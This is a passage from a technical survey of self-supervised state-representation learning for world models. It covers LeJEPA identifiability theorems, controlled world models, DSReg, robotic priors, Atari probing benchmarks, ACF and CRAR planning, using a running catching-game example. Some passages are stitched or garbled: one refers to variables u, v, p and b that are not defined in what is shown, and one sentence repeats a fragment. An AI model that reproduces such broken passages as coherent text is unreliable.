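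A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder so that related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, get learned states that are similar or predictable from one another. It doesn't reconstruct the pixels. An encoder could score perfectly on this objective by giving every image the same output. LeJEPA, a 2025 version, prevents this by pushing the learned states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others.

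Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved what this recipe recovers under the following assumptions:

- The world has $N$ independent variables $z$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution.
- At each step, every variable changes according to $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables. The overall distribution therefore stays the same over time.
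- The encoder has exactly $N$ outputs, and the learned states follow the standard Gaussian distribution exactly.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. An encoder can only do this if the observation determines the state.

If $h(z)$ is the learned state for a world in state $z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2\big] \ge 2(1-\rho)N$$

and the loss reaches this minimum only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

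The proof splits each learned feature into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations from one step to the next are $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. If $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, and a purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.81. Any curvature therefore raises the loss, so the best encoder must be linear, and the Gaussian requirement then restricts the linear map to a rotation. This rules out the stretch-and-squeeze mixtures. But $u$ and $v$ are linear, so if the two columns met the assumptions, LeJEPA's loss would not favor $p$ and $b$ over them.

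The result holds approximately when training is imperfect. Suppose there are two variables, $\rho = 0.9$, the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the loss is 5% above its minimum. The mean squared distance from a perfect rotation is then at most about 0.12, compared with a total variance of 2. Klindt and colleagues also studied worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a function of their present value plus independent noise. They proved that, among these worlds, only those with Gaussian variables have this guarantee. In the others, the most predictable feature is still a monotonic function of a true variable, but a nonlinear one.

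If the planning objective depends only on distances, such as the distance to a goal, the best plan in a rotated learned state is also the best plan in the world. But when the task is to catch a block, the reward depends on whether $p$ equals $b$, which picks out a particular direction that a planner would have to learn from rewards.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial worlds with up to 4,096 variables. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear formula explains. Rotation does not affect this measure. $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. It fell to 0.66 at 4,096, but rose to 0.9994 when they trained on larger batches.

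They also trained an encoder on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, $R^2$ rose from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.99$. When the angles came from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the learned state. Predicting the angles from the learned state worked better. With training pairs eight frames apart, the learned state explained 80% of the variance in one joint's angle and 78% in the other's. With neighbouring frames, it explained 71% for one joint and nothing for the other.

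The policy's data violated several assumptions because the angles were not Angles were not Gaussian, they wrapped around at the joint limits, and one joint changed more slowly than the other. The difference in speed may explain why one joint was missing from the representation. Over two frames, the slower joint's angle had a correlation of 0.999 with its earlier value, compared with 0.996 for the faster joint. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic function of the slower joint's angle would have a correlation of about $0.999^2 = 0.998$, which is still higher than 0.996. An encoder could then lower its loss by representing the slower joint twice, once directly and once through the quadratic function, and leaving out the faster joint.

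### What varied actions add

LeJEPA's theorem doesn't include actions, but "why didn't you go right?" is a question about an action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied an encoder together with a predictor that receives the learned state and an action. In their world, the next state is

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

where $a_t$ is the action, the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the effects of the state and the action, and $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise. The theorem assumes that:

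- the state has a standard Gaussian distribution that doesn't change over time;
- states and actions are jointly Gaussian;
- the observation determines the state;
- the learned state is exactly Gaussian;
- the predictor is continuous and flexible enough to represent the best prediction;
- training reaches the minimum.

The data must also meet two conditions. The first concerns how predictable each direction of the state is, measured as the share of variance in its next value that the present state and action explain. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest share is 0.6, all the others must exceed 0.36. If it is 0.99, the others must exceed 0.98, so a world with one slow variable and one fast one can easily violate this condition. The second condition is that the agent's actions vary in every possible direction, even when the state is the same.

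When these conditions hold, the encoder recovers the state up to an unknown rotation, and the predictor recovers the average effect of every action in the same rotated coordinates. Unlike the LeJEPA theorem, this result allows variables to persist for different lengths of time and to influence one another's next values.

The catching game shows why the actions must vary. A well-trained agent always moves towards the block, so in its data the paddle always goes left when the block is on the left. A model trained on this data can't distinguish movement caused by the action from a tendency of paddles to drift towards blocks. Both explanations predict the agent's normal play perfectly, but they imply different outcomes if the agent had chosen to move right instead.

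A little randomness in the actions solves the problem in principle, but a predictor that is accurate on the agent's usual behaviour can still be inaccurate when the actions are varied freely. Suppose a fraction $\sigma^2$ of the variance in the actions is random and the state determines the rest. Zhang and colleagues proved that a predictor's error on freely varied actions can then be $1/\sigma^2$ times its error on the agent's usual behaviour, or 100 times if 1% of the variance is random. Not every predictor will have an error this large.

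The experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear mappings from states to observations, and 100,000 transitions per run. Without randomness, the models made accurate predictions for the usual actions but poor ones for other actions. More randomness improved predictions for other actions and brought planned movements closer to their goals. Recovery of the state improved smoothly as the weaker direction became more predictable, with no jump at the theorem's threshold, so the predictability condition, though sufficient, is probably not necessary.

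Hidden causes are another obstacle. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) explains that a prediction for an action describes that action's effect only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Randomising the actions removes this problem.

### From a rotation to single variables

Rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so no test of the learned states' distribution can show which rotation the encoder has learned. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between the variables and the observed quantities, such as pixels. The set of observed quantities that a variable affects is called its footprint. If one variable affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 2 and 3, there are four dependencies in total. After a rotation that mixes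 the variables, each new feature affects all three pixels, which makes six.

The theorem starts from a learned state that is already correct up to a rotation, so with LeJEPA it inherits all of LeJEPA's assumptions. The observations must also change smoothly enough with the variables to have derivatives almost everywhere. There are two further conditions:

- No two variables may have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another.
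- The effects of different variables on an observed quantity must not cancel in a fixed mixture.

Under these conditions, each feature that DSReg finds equals one true variable, except that the order and signs remain unknown. If two variables affect exactly the same pixels, mixing them adds no dependencies, so the method can't separate them.

The condition about cancellation excludes cases such as a sensor that reports $b - p$ directly. This reading depends on both $b$ and $p$ but only on $v$, so counting dependencies would favour the mixture. The mixture could even help an explanation, but it would not recover the variables of the world. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the method failed when all observations were linear and worked well once roughly a tenth of each observed quantity came from a nonlinear function.

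DSReg estimates how the observations respond to small changes in the learned state, then minimises the total size of these responses, which is easier than minimising their number. It needs no labels and doesn't retrain the encoder. To score the result, the researchers paired each learned feature with one true variable and averaged the absolute correlations. A perfect match scores 1, but an even mixture of two independent variables, such as $u$ and $v$, still scores 0.71, so even thoroughly mixed features can get a middling score.

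| Images | Variables | Score before DSReg | Score after DSReg | Variance a linear readout explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured parts that change in brightness | 8 | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
| Objects that each move along their own lane | 8 | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 3DShapes, a standard set of rendered rooms | 6 | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

The last column is the same before and after DSReg because a rotation neither adds nor removes information. Three standard methods that chose rotations using only the learned states, not the observations, left the variables about as mixed as before. On 3DShapes, two older methods that reconstruct images scored below 0.28, but the researchers had not tuned them for this test.

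The 3DShapes results also show how much measures of disentanglement can differ. The same DSReg features score 0.90 on one common measure, 0.84 on another and 0.42 on a third. All three scores are much higher than they were before DSReg, but they give very different impressions of how close the features are to perfect.

Separate variables also help a program that can use only a few features at a time. The researchers mixed the true states of three simulated environments with a random rotation, then fitted simple models to 64 transitions, allowing each prediction only two inputs. After DSReg undid the mixing, the control error fell from 1.24 to 0.85 for a robot arm that slides a puck, and from 1.45 to 1.10 for pushing a block. A short explanation can also use only a few variables, although the researchers didn't test explanations.

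### The catching game against the assumptions

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Does the catching game meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian variables | all three | No. Positions are limited to the grid, and a good player brings the paddle's column close to the block's. |
| The same distribution at every step | all three | Roughly, if the data come from many rounds. |
| Linear change plus Gaussian noise | all three | No. The block falls one row at a time and then starts again at the top. |
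| The observation determines the state | all three | Yes. |
| Equal persistence of all variables | LeJEPA | No. The block's column stays fixed during a round, while its row changes at every step. |
| Varied actions in the same state | controlled world models | No, if the agent always plays its best move. |
| A different footprint for each variable | DSReg | No, for the block's column and row. |

The last row of the table follows from which pixels each variable can affect. The paddle's column affects only the pixels in the bottom row of the screen. The block's column and row can each affect any pixel, so they have the same footprint. DSReg could therefore in principle separate the paddle from the block, but it couldn't separate the block's column from its row.

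Zheng and colleagues allow a fixed transformation of the image before the method runs, which can help separate variables that affect the same pixels. For example, we could add up the brightness of each row and each column of pixels. The block's row affects only the row totals, and its column affects only the column totals. The totals alone aren't enough, because the paddle's column and the block's column both affect the column totals. But if we use the pixels and the totals together, each of the three variables affects a different set of values. A person still has to devise this transformation, so the approach requires some expert design.

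Horizontal and vertical position probably cause the same difficulty in dSprites, a standard set of images of a single shape moving around the screen. DSReg scored only 0.60 on dSprites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to the encoder, since a linear readout explained only about 53% of the variance in the true variables. In their own test images, by contrast, the lanes give every object a different footprint.

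A method can still work when its assumptions don't hold. When Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on data in which some variables were correlated or rarely took certain values, DSReg still improved the scores. But all their images were simulated or rendered, and the Reacher results show how much a goal-directed policy can disturb the encoder. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk. A designer could train the encoder on such data and then use it to explain a goal-directed agent. That would remove the conflict during training, but the agent may spend much of its time in situations that random exploration rarely reaches.

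Robots' measurements of their own bodies are another source of information. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, train one part of the learned state to match readings such as joint positions and the state of the gripper. They prove that, under their assumptions, this part recovers the physical variables up to a linear mixture and a shift. We already know what each reading measures, and someone who has the readings can fit the formula that undoes the mixture. Objects outside the robot, such as a cup on a table, don't come with such readings.

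Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a more modest goal in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*. They argue that a task often depends on only some of the variables, as driving depends on other cars' positions but not their colours. They prove that a learner can separate the relevant part of a state from the rest without assuming a particular kind of distribution. This helps with planning, but it doesn't by itself untangle the variables within the relevant part. Keeping only that part may also discard what an explanation needs, such as the block's row in the catching game.

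### Order, sign and the missing name

Suppose all the assumptions hold and DSReg works perfectly. The learned features have mean 0 and variance 1, so the moment with the paddle in column 20 and the block in column 12, row 28, might appear as (0.63, 0.14, −0.91). The first number is the block's column with its sign reversed, the second is the paddle's column, and the third is the block's row, also with its sign reversed. Three features can be ordered and signed in 48 ways, all equally correct under the theorem.

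These differences are harmless to a program that handles them consistently. Kori and Russo describe two models of a table that store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots. Both models make the same predictions and decisions if the actions are relabelled to match. The differences do matter to a reader, because a reversed sign turns "the block is to the left" into "the block is to the right". Retraining the encoder may also change the order and the signs, so labels from one version can be wrong for the next.

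Learned variables are much easier to name once they are separate. Zheng and colleagues gave a program a few labelled examples for each true variable. It picked the single learned feature that correlated best with the variable and fit a straight line to predict one from the other. On the two sets of images with eight variables, the program's predictions were worse than always guessing the average before DSReg, but explained 88% and 90% of the variance after it.

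Those labels came from people who already knew which variables to look for. If an encoder isolates a variable that nobody has thought of, there are no labelled examples to match it with. Someone would have to compare images where the learned feature is high with images where it is low and work out what differs. No theorem about the encoder guarantees that they will succeed, or that the name they choose will help others predict the agent.

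## Experiments that compare learned states with the known true state

A simulator records the true position of every object. Researchers can withhold these positions from an encoder during training and use them afterwards to check what the encoder has learned. The result depends heavily on the training objective. Lesort and colleagues sort the main objectives into four kinds: reconstructing the observation, predicting the next state, recovering the action, and obeying general rules of physics. Other objectives use rewards or comparisons between observations.

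### What each objective keeps

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder $\psi$, which redraws the image from the learned state $x_t$. Training minimises

$$\lVert o_t - \psi(x_t)\rVert^2$$

This loss adds up errors over pixels, so large objects count for more than small ones, whether or not they affect the task. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *S-RL Toolbox*, observed that autoencoders don't redraw objects that are too small. Suppose the paddle and the block in the catching game are each one white pixel on a black screen of 1,296 pixels. A decoder that always draws a black screen gets all but two pixels right, so the encoder gains little by representing either object. Echchahed and Castro describe a related problem with noisy backgrounds, where the encoder may preserve the noise instead of the few pixels that matter.

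A forward model $f$ predicts the next learned state from the present one and the action, with the loss

$$\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The encoder can now ignore the background, but it can also collapse to a constant output, which LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement prevents. Even without collapse, the loss doesn't separate relevant information from irrelevant information, because both can be predictable. During a round of the catching game, all three quantities are predictable, but a clock in the corner of the screen would be too.

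An inverse model does the reverse and predicts the action from two consecutive learned states. Its loss is

$$-\log P(a_t \mid x_t, x_{t+1})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the action that the agent took. In the catching game, the paddle's column is enough for this, so the encoder can drop the block entirely. It may not even keep the whole column. Away from the walls, the remainder after dividing the column by three already reveals whether the paddle went left, went right or stayed. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, used a linear inverse model, which favours a feature that changes in equal steps. They also collected their data with random actions. With data from an agent that always moves towards the block, the encoder could predict the action from the side on which the block lies, without representing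 the paddle's movement at all.

Training the encoder to predict the reward makes it represent the block, but only partly. Every reward in the catching game before the last move is zero, so an encoder that predicts only the next reward needs no information about distance until the block is one row above the paddle. *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) keeps every variable that affects a reward directly or through other variables at later steps. That includes both columns and the row, but not the clock. Its guarantee covers linear worlds with Gaussian noise, and only up to an unknown rotation or reflection. Other methods train the encoder so that distances between learned states match bisimulation distances. Echchahed and Castro warn that these methods can also collapse when rewards are rare.

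Contrastive objectives avoid collapse by making the encoder tell observations apart. The model has to pick the true next frame from a set that also contains frames from other moments. If $g$ scores how well two learned states fit together, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{g(x_t,\,x_{t+1})}}{\sum_j e^{g(x_t,\,x_j)}}$$

where the sum covers the whole set. A constant encoder could only guess. But the encoder needs no more information than it takes to pick the right frame. In the next frame of the catching game, the block is in the same column and one row lower. If all positions are equally common, a random frame fits this description once in 1,296 times. With 63 wrong frames in the set, the block alone identifies the right one about 95% of the time, and the paddle adds little.

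### Rules of physics as a training objective

*Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge* (Jonschkowski, 2018) describes a method that Jonschkowski and Oliver Brock published in 2015. The method trains an encoder on "robotic priors", which are assumptions about how the world changes when a robot acts. In the table, $\Delta x_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$ is the change in the learned state, and $t$ and $k$ are two times when the robot took the same action.

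| Assumption | Loss, averaged over the data |
|---|---|
| States change gradually | $\lVert \Delta x_t \rVert^2$ |
| The same action causes changes of the same size | $(\lVert \Delta x_k \rVert - \lVert \Delta x_t \rVert)^2$ |
| In similar states, the same action causes the same change | $e^{-\lVert x_k - x_t \rVert^2}\,\lVert \Delta x_k - \Delta x_t \rVert^2$ |
| If the same action earned different rewards, the states differ | $e^{-\lVert x_k - x_t \rVert^2}$, only for pairs with different rewards |

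A fifth assumption, that few features matter, has no loss because the designer fixes the number of features in advance. A constant encoder would reduce the first three losses to zero, so only the fourth loss pushes states apart. The third loss then spreads this separation backwards in time, because it favors distinguishing two states that lead to distinguishable states after the same action, even if their immediate rewards are equal.

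In the first experiment, a simulated robot took 5,000 random steps in a square room with walls of different colours. It received a reward in one corner and a penalty for touching a wall. A linear encoder reduced each camera image from 768 numbers to two features. When Jonschkowski plotted the learned states, they formed a square with the rewards laid out as in the room. Images from an overhead camera produced a blurrier version of the same square. The axes could be rotated or flipped.

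In another task, the robot controlled a red slot car while a green one moved at random on the same track and affected nothing. With two features, the learned states formed a ring that followed the red car around the track. With five features, the green car also appeared, though more weakly. According to Jonschkowski, the same speed sometimes threw the red car off the track and sometimes didn't, and the encoder used the green car's position to account for the difference. An explanation built on these features could therefore include the green car, even though it has no influence on the outcome.

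Results were better in the room, where the learned states stayed on a plane that matched the robot's position even with seven moving distractors and five available features. But the distractors differed from their background only in the image's red channel, so a linear encoder could filter them out by ignoring that channel, which is easier than filtering out most real clutter.

### Scoring the match

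Jonschkowski judged these matches mainly from coloured plots. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (2017) applied the priors to larger images of a robot's hand and proposed a score based on nearest neighbours. For each observation, a program finds the $k$ observations with the closest learned states and measures how far apart the true states $s$ are:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s' \in \text{neighbours}} \lVert s - s' \rVert^2$$

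If an encoder for the catching game kept everything except the block's column, the neighbours would have random block columns. The error would be about 216, the average squared difference between two random columns out of 36. But the score can't detect mixing, because the rotated columns $u$ and $v$ preserve all distances and so get the same error as the true columns.

A probe is a small model that predicts a true variable from the learned state while the encoder stays fixed. Researchers usually make it linear, so that a good prediction is due to the encoder rather than the probe. But even a linear probe can combine all the features, so $u$ and $v$ get a perfect score. A high probe score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that any single feature encodes it.

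To test for separate features, researchers fit one model for each pair of a learned feature and a true variable, and arrange the $R^2$ values in a matrix. The table shows this matrix for a learned state made up of $u$, $v$ and the block's row, assuming all positions are independent and equally common.

| Learned feature | Paddle's column | Block's column | Block's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
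| $v$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Block's row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the features were fully separate, each row and each column would contain one 1 and zeros elsewhere. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) reduces the matrix to two numbers. It pairs each learned feature with one true variable so that the paired values are as high as possible, then reports the average paired value and the average of the largest other value in each row. Here these are 0.67 and 0.33, while a perfect result would be 1 and 0. Even a perfect encoder can score above 0 on the second number if the true variables depend on each other. For example, when a good player keeps the paddle under the block, the horizontal position of each predicts that of the other.

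A quicker score, which Raffin and colleagues call ground-truth correlation, is the strongest correlation between each true variable and any single learned feature. It doesn't measure what else that feature correlates with, and a state with hundreds of features has many chances to include one that matches fairly well.

### A target that no action moves

In 2018, Raffin and colleagues compared the objectives on a simulated mobile robot that drives to a target. The table gives the nearest-neighbour errors. The variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that also pushes the learned states towards a preset distribution.

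| Training objective | Target always in the same place | Target moves between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None (true position) | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Autoencoder | 0.017 | 0.721 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Robotic priors | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| Forward model | 0.511 | 1.156 |
| Inverse model | 0.019 | 0.770 |
| Forward and inverse model | 0.016 | 0.747 |

With a fixed target, the only state to recover is the robot's own position, and most of the objectives recover it well. When the target moves between episodes, the true state is the robot's position relative to the target. The inverse model's error is then 40 times as high, because the robot's actions don't move the target, just as the agent's actions don't move the block in the catching game.

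Robotic priors have the lowest error of the trained encoders in the second column, but an agent that used them earned an average reward of only 5 out of a possible 250 after two million training steps. An agent whose encoder had random, untrained weights earned 163. In the 2019 paper, Raffin and colleagues explain that the priors produce a separate cluster of learned states for each episode. Neighbours in a cluster share a target, which probably explains the low error, but what the agent learns in one cluster doesn't carry over to the next. The same failure could occur in the catching game, because the block's column stays fixed for a whole round.

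The 2019 paper combines objectives in an attempt to capture both positions. In SRL Splits, the learned state has 200 features. The inverse model trains two of them, and reconstruction and reward prediction train the other 198. SRL Combination applies all three losses to all 200 features. The next table shows results for a wheeled robot under an overhead camera, again with a target that moves between episodes. The correlations are averages over the horizontal and vertical positions.

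| Learned state | Correlation with robot's position | Correlation with target's position | Reward (maximum 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1 | 1 | 244 |
| SRL Splits | 0.98 | 0.67 | 238 |
| SRL Combination | 0.96 | 0.21 | 217 |
| Autoencoder | 0.52 | 0.23 | 230 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.57 | 0.46 | 202 |
| Robotic priors | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1 |

Keeping the losses separate greatly improved recovery of the target. But the clean separation of the robot's position is partly due to the designers, who knew that it has two coordinates and reserved two features for it. They reserved ten features for a robot arm.

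Adding a loss can make a learned state worse. On the mobile robot, adding a forward model to SRL Splits raised the state's correlation with the robot's position to 0.99 but lowered its correlation with the target's position from about 0.52 to 0.32. The reward after two million steps was 160, compared with 220 without the forward model.

An agent's reward is a poor guide to how well its learned state matches the true state. The autoencoder's features matched the true positions less closely than SRL Combination's did, but the agent using them earned more reward. In the robot-arm task, the agent using an untrained encoder earned 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for SRL Splits and 4.2 for the true positions. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random features preserve enough information when the images are simple. Success on simple images is therefore weak evidence that an encoder learned anything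 from training, unless the researchers also report results for an untrained encoder.

### Twenty-two Atari games

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a larger test from commercial games. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used annotated source code to work out which bytes hold which variables, and labelled 308 variables in 22 games, such as the positions of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the number of lives left.

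They also proposed ST-DIM, a contrastive method that works on image patches. Given the whole current frame, the model has to pick out a patch of the next frame from among patches at the same place in other frames. It also makes a similar comparison between single patches of the two frames. In the catching game, this would remove the shortcut described earlier. The block's position rarely helps to identify a patch at the bottom of the screen, so the encoder has to represent the paddle as well.

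Every encoder produced 256 features. For each variable, the researchers trained a linear probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. The table gives the average F1 score for four of the games, using frames from agents that acted at random. F1 measures classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Pixel prediction means predicting the next frame's pixels, and CPC is an older contrastive method. The supervised encoder learned directly from the labels.

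| Method | Berzerk | Bowling | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| CPC | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| ST-DIM | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Supervised encoder | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

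The variational autoencoder barely improved on an encoder with random weights in these games, and in Freeway it did far worse, scoring 0.01 against 0.50. ST-DIM came close to the supervised encoder in Bowling and Breakout, but not in Boxing. Anand and colleagues state that they measured only how well a linear function can recover each variable, not disentanglement, so a score of 0.88 in Breakout could come from 256 features that each mix information about the ball, the paddle and the bricks.

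### How the methods compare today

Most newer methods train the encoder together with the policy, often with reconstruction, forward and inverse models, and reward prediction as side tasks. Echchahed and Castro divide the field into six classes. Metric-based methods, such as those that use bisimulation, have guarantees but struggle when rewards are rare. Side tasks still provide a training signal when rewards are rare, but they add settings to tune. Data augmentation alters the images, for example by cropping them, to make the agent robust to irrelevant visual changes, but it doesn't directly organise the learned state. Contrastive methods depend on well-chosen negative examples, while non-contrastive methods use none and need another way to prevent collapse. Attention-based methods focus on parts of the image and can show a person which ones, but they add parameters and may generalise poorly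 to new settings.

The survey does not name a best method overall, and it advises researchers to claim an advantage only for a kind of environment, such as one with distracting backgrounds. Researchers usually measure the agent's total reward, since true states are rarely available outside simulators. Echchahed and Castro also report a test that needs less computation, in which linear probes predict the reward and an expert's action from the learned state. The accuracy of these probes correlates strongly with how well an agent later performs. The probes are less informative about whether a learned state can help explain what the agent does. In the catching game, for example, a learned state that contained only which side the block is on would pass the action test perfectly.

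### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), the method that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced in October 2025, aims at separate features directly. It assumes that one of the available actions, $a_0$, is to do nothing. For every other action $a$, it estimates how much more likely a transition is under $a$ than under $a_0$:

$$\log \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a_0)}$$

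Variables that the action doesn't affect cancel out of this ratio. Suppose that in a noisy catching game, the paddle moves left with probability 0.9 under "left" and 0.1 under "stay". Under either action, the block falls with probability 0.8 and otherwise hangs in the air. The probability that the paddle moves left and the block falls is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under "left" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 under "stay", a ratio of 9. If the block hangs in the air, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.02, and the ratio is again 9.

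The model scores the likelihood of each learned feature's next value separately, then adds up the scores. Training combines three main losses. A contrastive forward loss and an inverse loss preserve the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but neither rules out a rotation of the features. The third loss trains classifiers to recognise each action from the ratio above. The ratio for "left" needs two scores in the rotated features $u$ and $v$, but only one in the true columns.

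The theorem makes this difference precise. It assumes that:

- the true variables are continuous, the possible states form one connected region, and the true state, the image and the learned state determine one another smoothly;
- for every variable, at least one action has an effect that differs from doing nothing;
- the scores match the true transition probabilities;
- for every action, the difference from doing nothing depends on at most one learned feature (the sparsity condition).

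Each learned feature is then an invertible function of one true variable. The order of the features remains unknown, and their scale may be stretched or reversed. DSReg leaves only order and sign undetermined, but it needs a state that is already correct up to a rotation. The weak point of ACF's theorem is its sparsity condition, which applies to the trained model and not the world. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the classifiers encourage sparsity, since each must detect what distinguishes its action, but they don't prove it.

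They tested ACF on small images of three grid tasks, with 150,000 transitions and five training runs for each. The grids break the assumption of continuous variables. ACF separated the variables better than three other methods on all three tasks:

- In Taxi, a passenger changes position only by riding in the taxi, so the two positions are not independent. ACF still found features for the passenger's position. When the researchers varied one of these features, the passenger moved in the corresponding images.
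- In FourRooms, the agent can turn, and "forward" changes its horizontal or vertical position depending on the direction it faces. This caused trouble for all the other methods. One of them, Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), assumes that each action affects the same variables everywhere.
- In DoorKey, the state also includes a key and a door. The door's position changes between episodes, but no action moves it, and ACF failed to isolate its vertical coordinate. DMS partly recovered the door's position, because it also uses the sparse dependencies among the variables themselves.

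The researchers also removed parts of ACF in DoorKey, the hardest of the tasks, and measured the effect.

| Version | Average paired $R^2$ (ideal: 1) | Average largest other $R^2$ (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Without the comparison with doing nothing | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A paired value of 0.57 is well short of full recovery, although the average includes the door's position, which ACF doesn't aim to separate. More surprisingly, the comparison with doing nothing, the method's central idea, adds only 0.06, less than the standard deviation of 0.08 between runs without it. The forward loss matters far more. Giving each feature its own score also seems to help, since an older method with forward and inverse losses separated the variables better with this change.

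Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues say that the controllable variables ACF finds align with an expert-designed representation. That representation is the simulator's own list of variables, such as the agent's coordinates, the direction it faces and whether it holds the key. For these variables, ACF learns from pixels part of what a designer would otherwise specify by hand.

In the catching game, ACF could isolate the paddle's column by comparing "left" with "stay". No action moves the block, so the guarantee doesn't cover its column and row. The forward loss favors keeping them, but the encoder may store them mixed with each other or with the paddle's column. A reader who asks why the paddle went left would get a separate feature for the paddle's column, but might have to untangle the other features to find the block.

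## Experiments in planning on learned states

To plan with a learned state, an agent also needs a model that predicts how each action changes that state and what reward follows. François-Lavet and colleagues trained the encoder and the model together in an agent called CRAR (Combined Reinforcement via Abstract Representations).

### How CRAR learns and plans

CRAR's encoder $\phi$ turns an observation $o$ into a learned state $x$. Small networks then make four predictions from $x$ and an action $a$:

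- the change in the learned state, $\tau(x,a)$;
- the reward, $\rho(x,a)$;
- the discount factor, $g(x,a)$, which is zero if the action ends the round;
- the action value, $Q(x,a)$.

Each prediction has a squared-error loss, and all four losses train the encoder. The transition loss trains a forward model that predicts the next state as $x+\tau(x,a)$. On its own, this loss would let the encoder collapse to a constant output, because the model would then only have to predict no change. The other losses work against this collapse, because a constant state can't predict rewards or values. But the transition loss still favours dropping information, especially about moments long before any reward, such as when the block is still near the top in the catching game.

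François-Lavet and colleagues therefore add a loss that keeps states apart. For two random states $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the agent's memory, it is

$$e^{-5\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert}$$

The loss is 1 for two identical states, 0.08 for states half a unit apart, and 0.007 for states a full unit apart. It resembles the robotic prior that separates states with different rewards, but it needs no rewards. It also applies to consecutive states, which are the hardest to tell apart. Another penalty keeps every feature between −1 and 1, so the encoder can't lower the loss just by producing larger numbers.

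An optional loss is meant to make the features readable. The designer picks a direction $v(a)$ for each action, and training minimises

$$-\cos\big(\tau(x,a),\,v(a)\big)$$

where only the first few features count. For the catching game, the researchers chose (1, 1) for one action and (−1, 1) for the other. The first feature then rises or falls with the action, as the paddle's column does, and the second rises at every step, as the block's row does. The loss can't be fully satisfied at a wall. If the paddle is stuck and only the second feature changes, the cosine is 0.71 instead of 1. Nobody has to label any images, but the designer does decide in advance what two of the three features should track.

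To choose a move, CRAR simulates sequences of actions in the learned state. Its estimate of an action's value at depth $d$ is

$$\hat Q^{d}(x,a) = \rho(x,a) + g(x,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q^{d-1}\big(x+\tau(x,a),\,a'\big)$$

and at depth zero it is simply $Q(x,a)$. CRAR adds up the estimates for every depth from zero to a chosen limit and takes the action with the highest total. Prediction errors usually grow with depth, and including the shallow estimates makes the choice less dependent on the distant ones. To save computation, the planner follows only the actions that $Q$ rates highest. In the maze tests with rewards, it tried all four actions at the first step and the best two at each later step. For a depth of six, that means 128 sequences instead of 4,096.

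### Mazes, falling blocks and negative images

The simplest test was a single maze without rewards, which the agent saw as 48-by-48-pixel images. CRAR learned a state with two features from 5,000 random transitions. In a plot of all possible positions, the learned states reflected the layout of the maze. A standard method that arranges images by visual similarity didn't produce a meaningful map, because it ignores which positions are one move apart.

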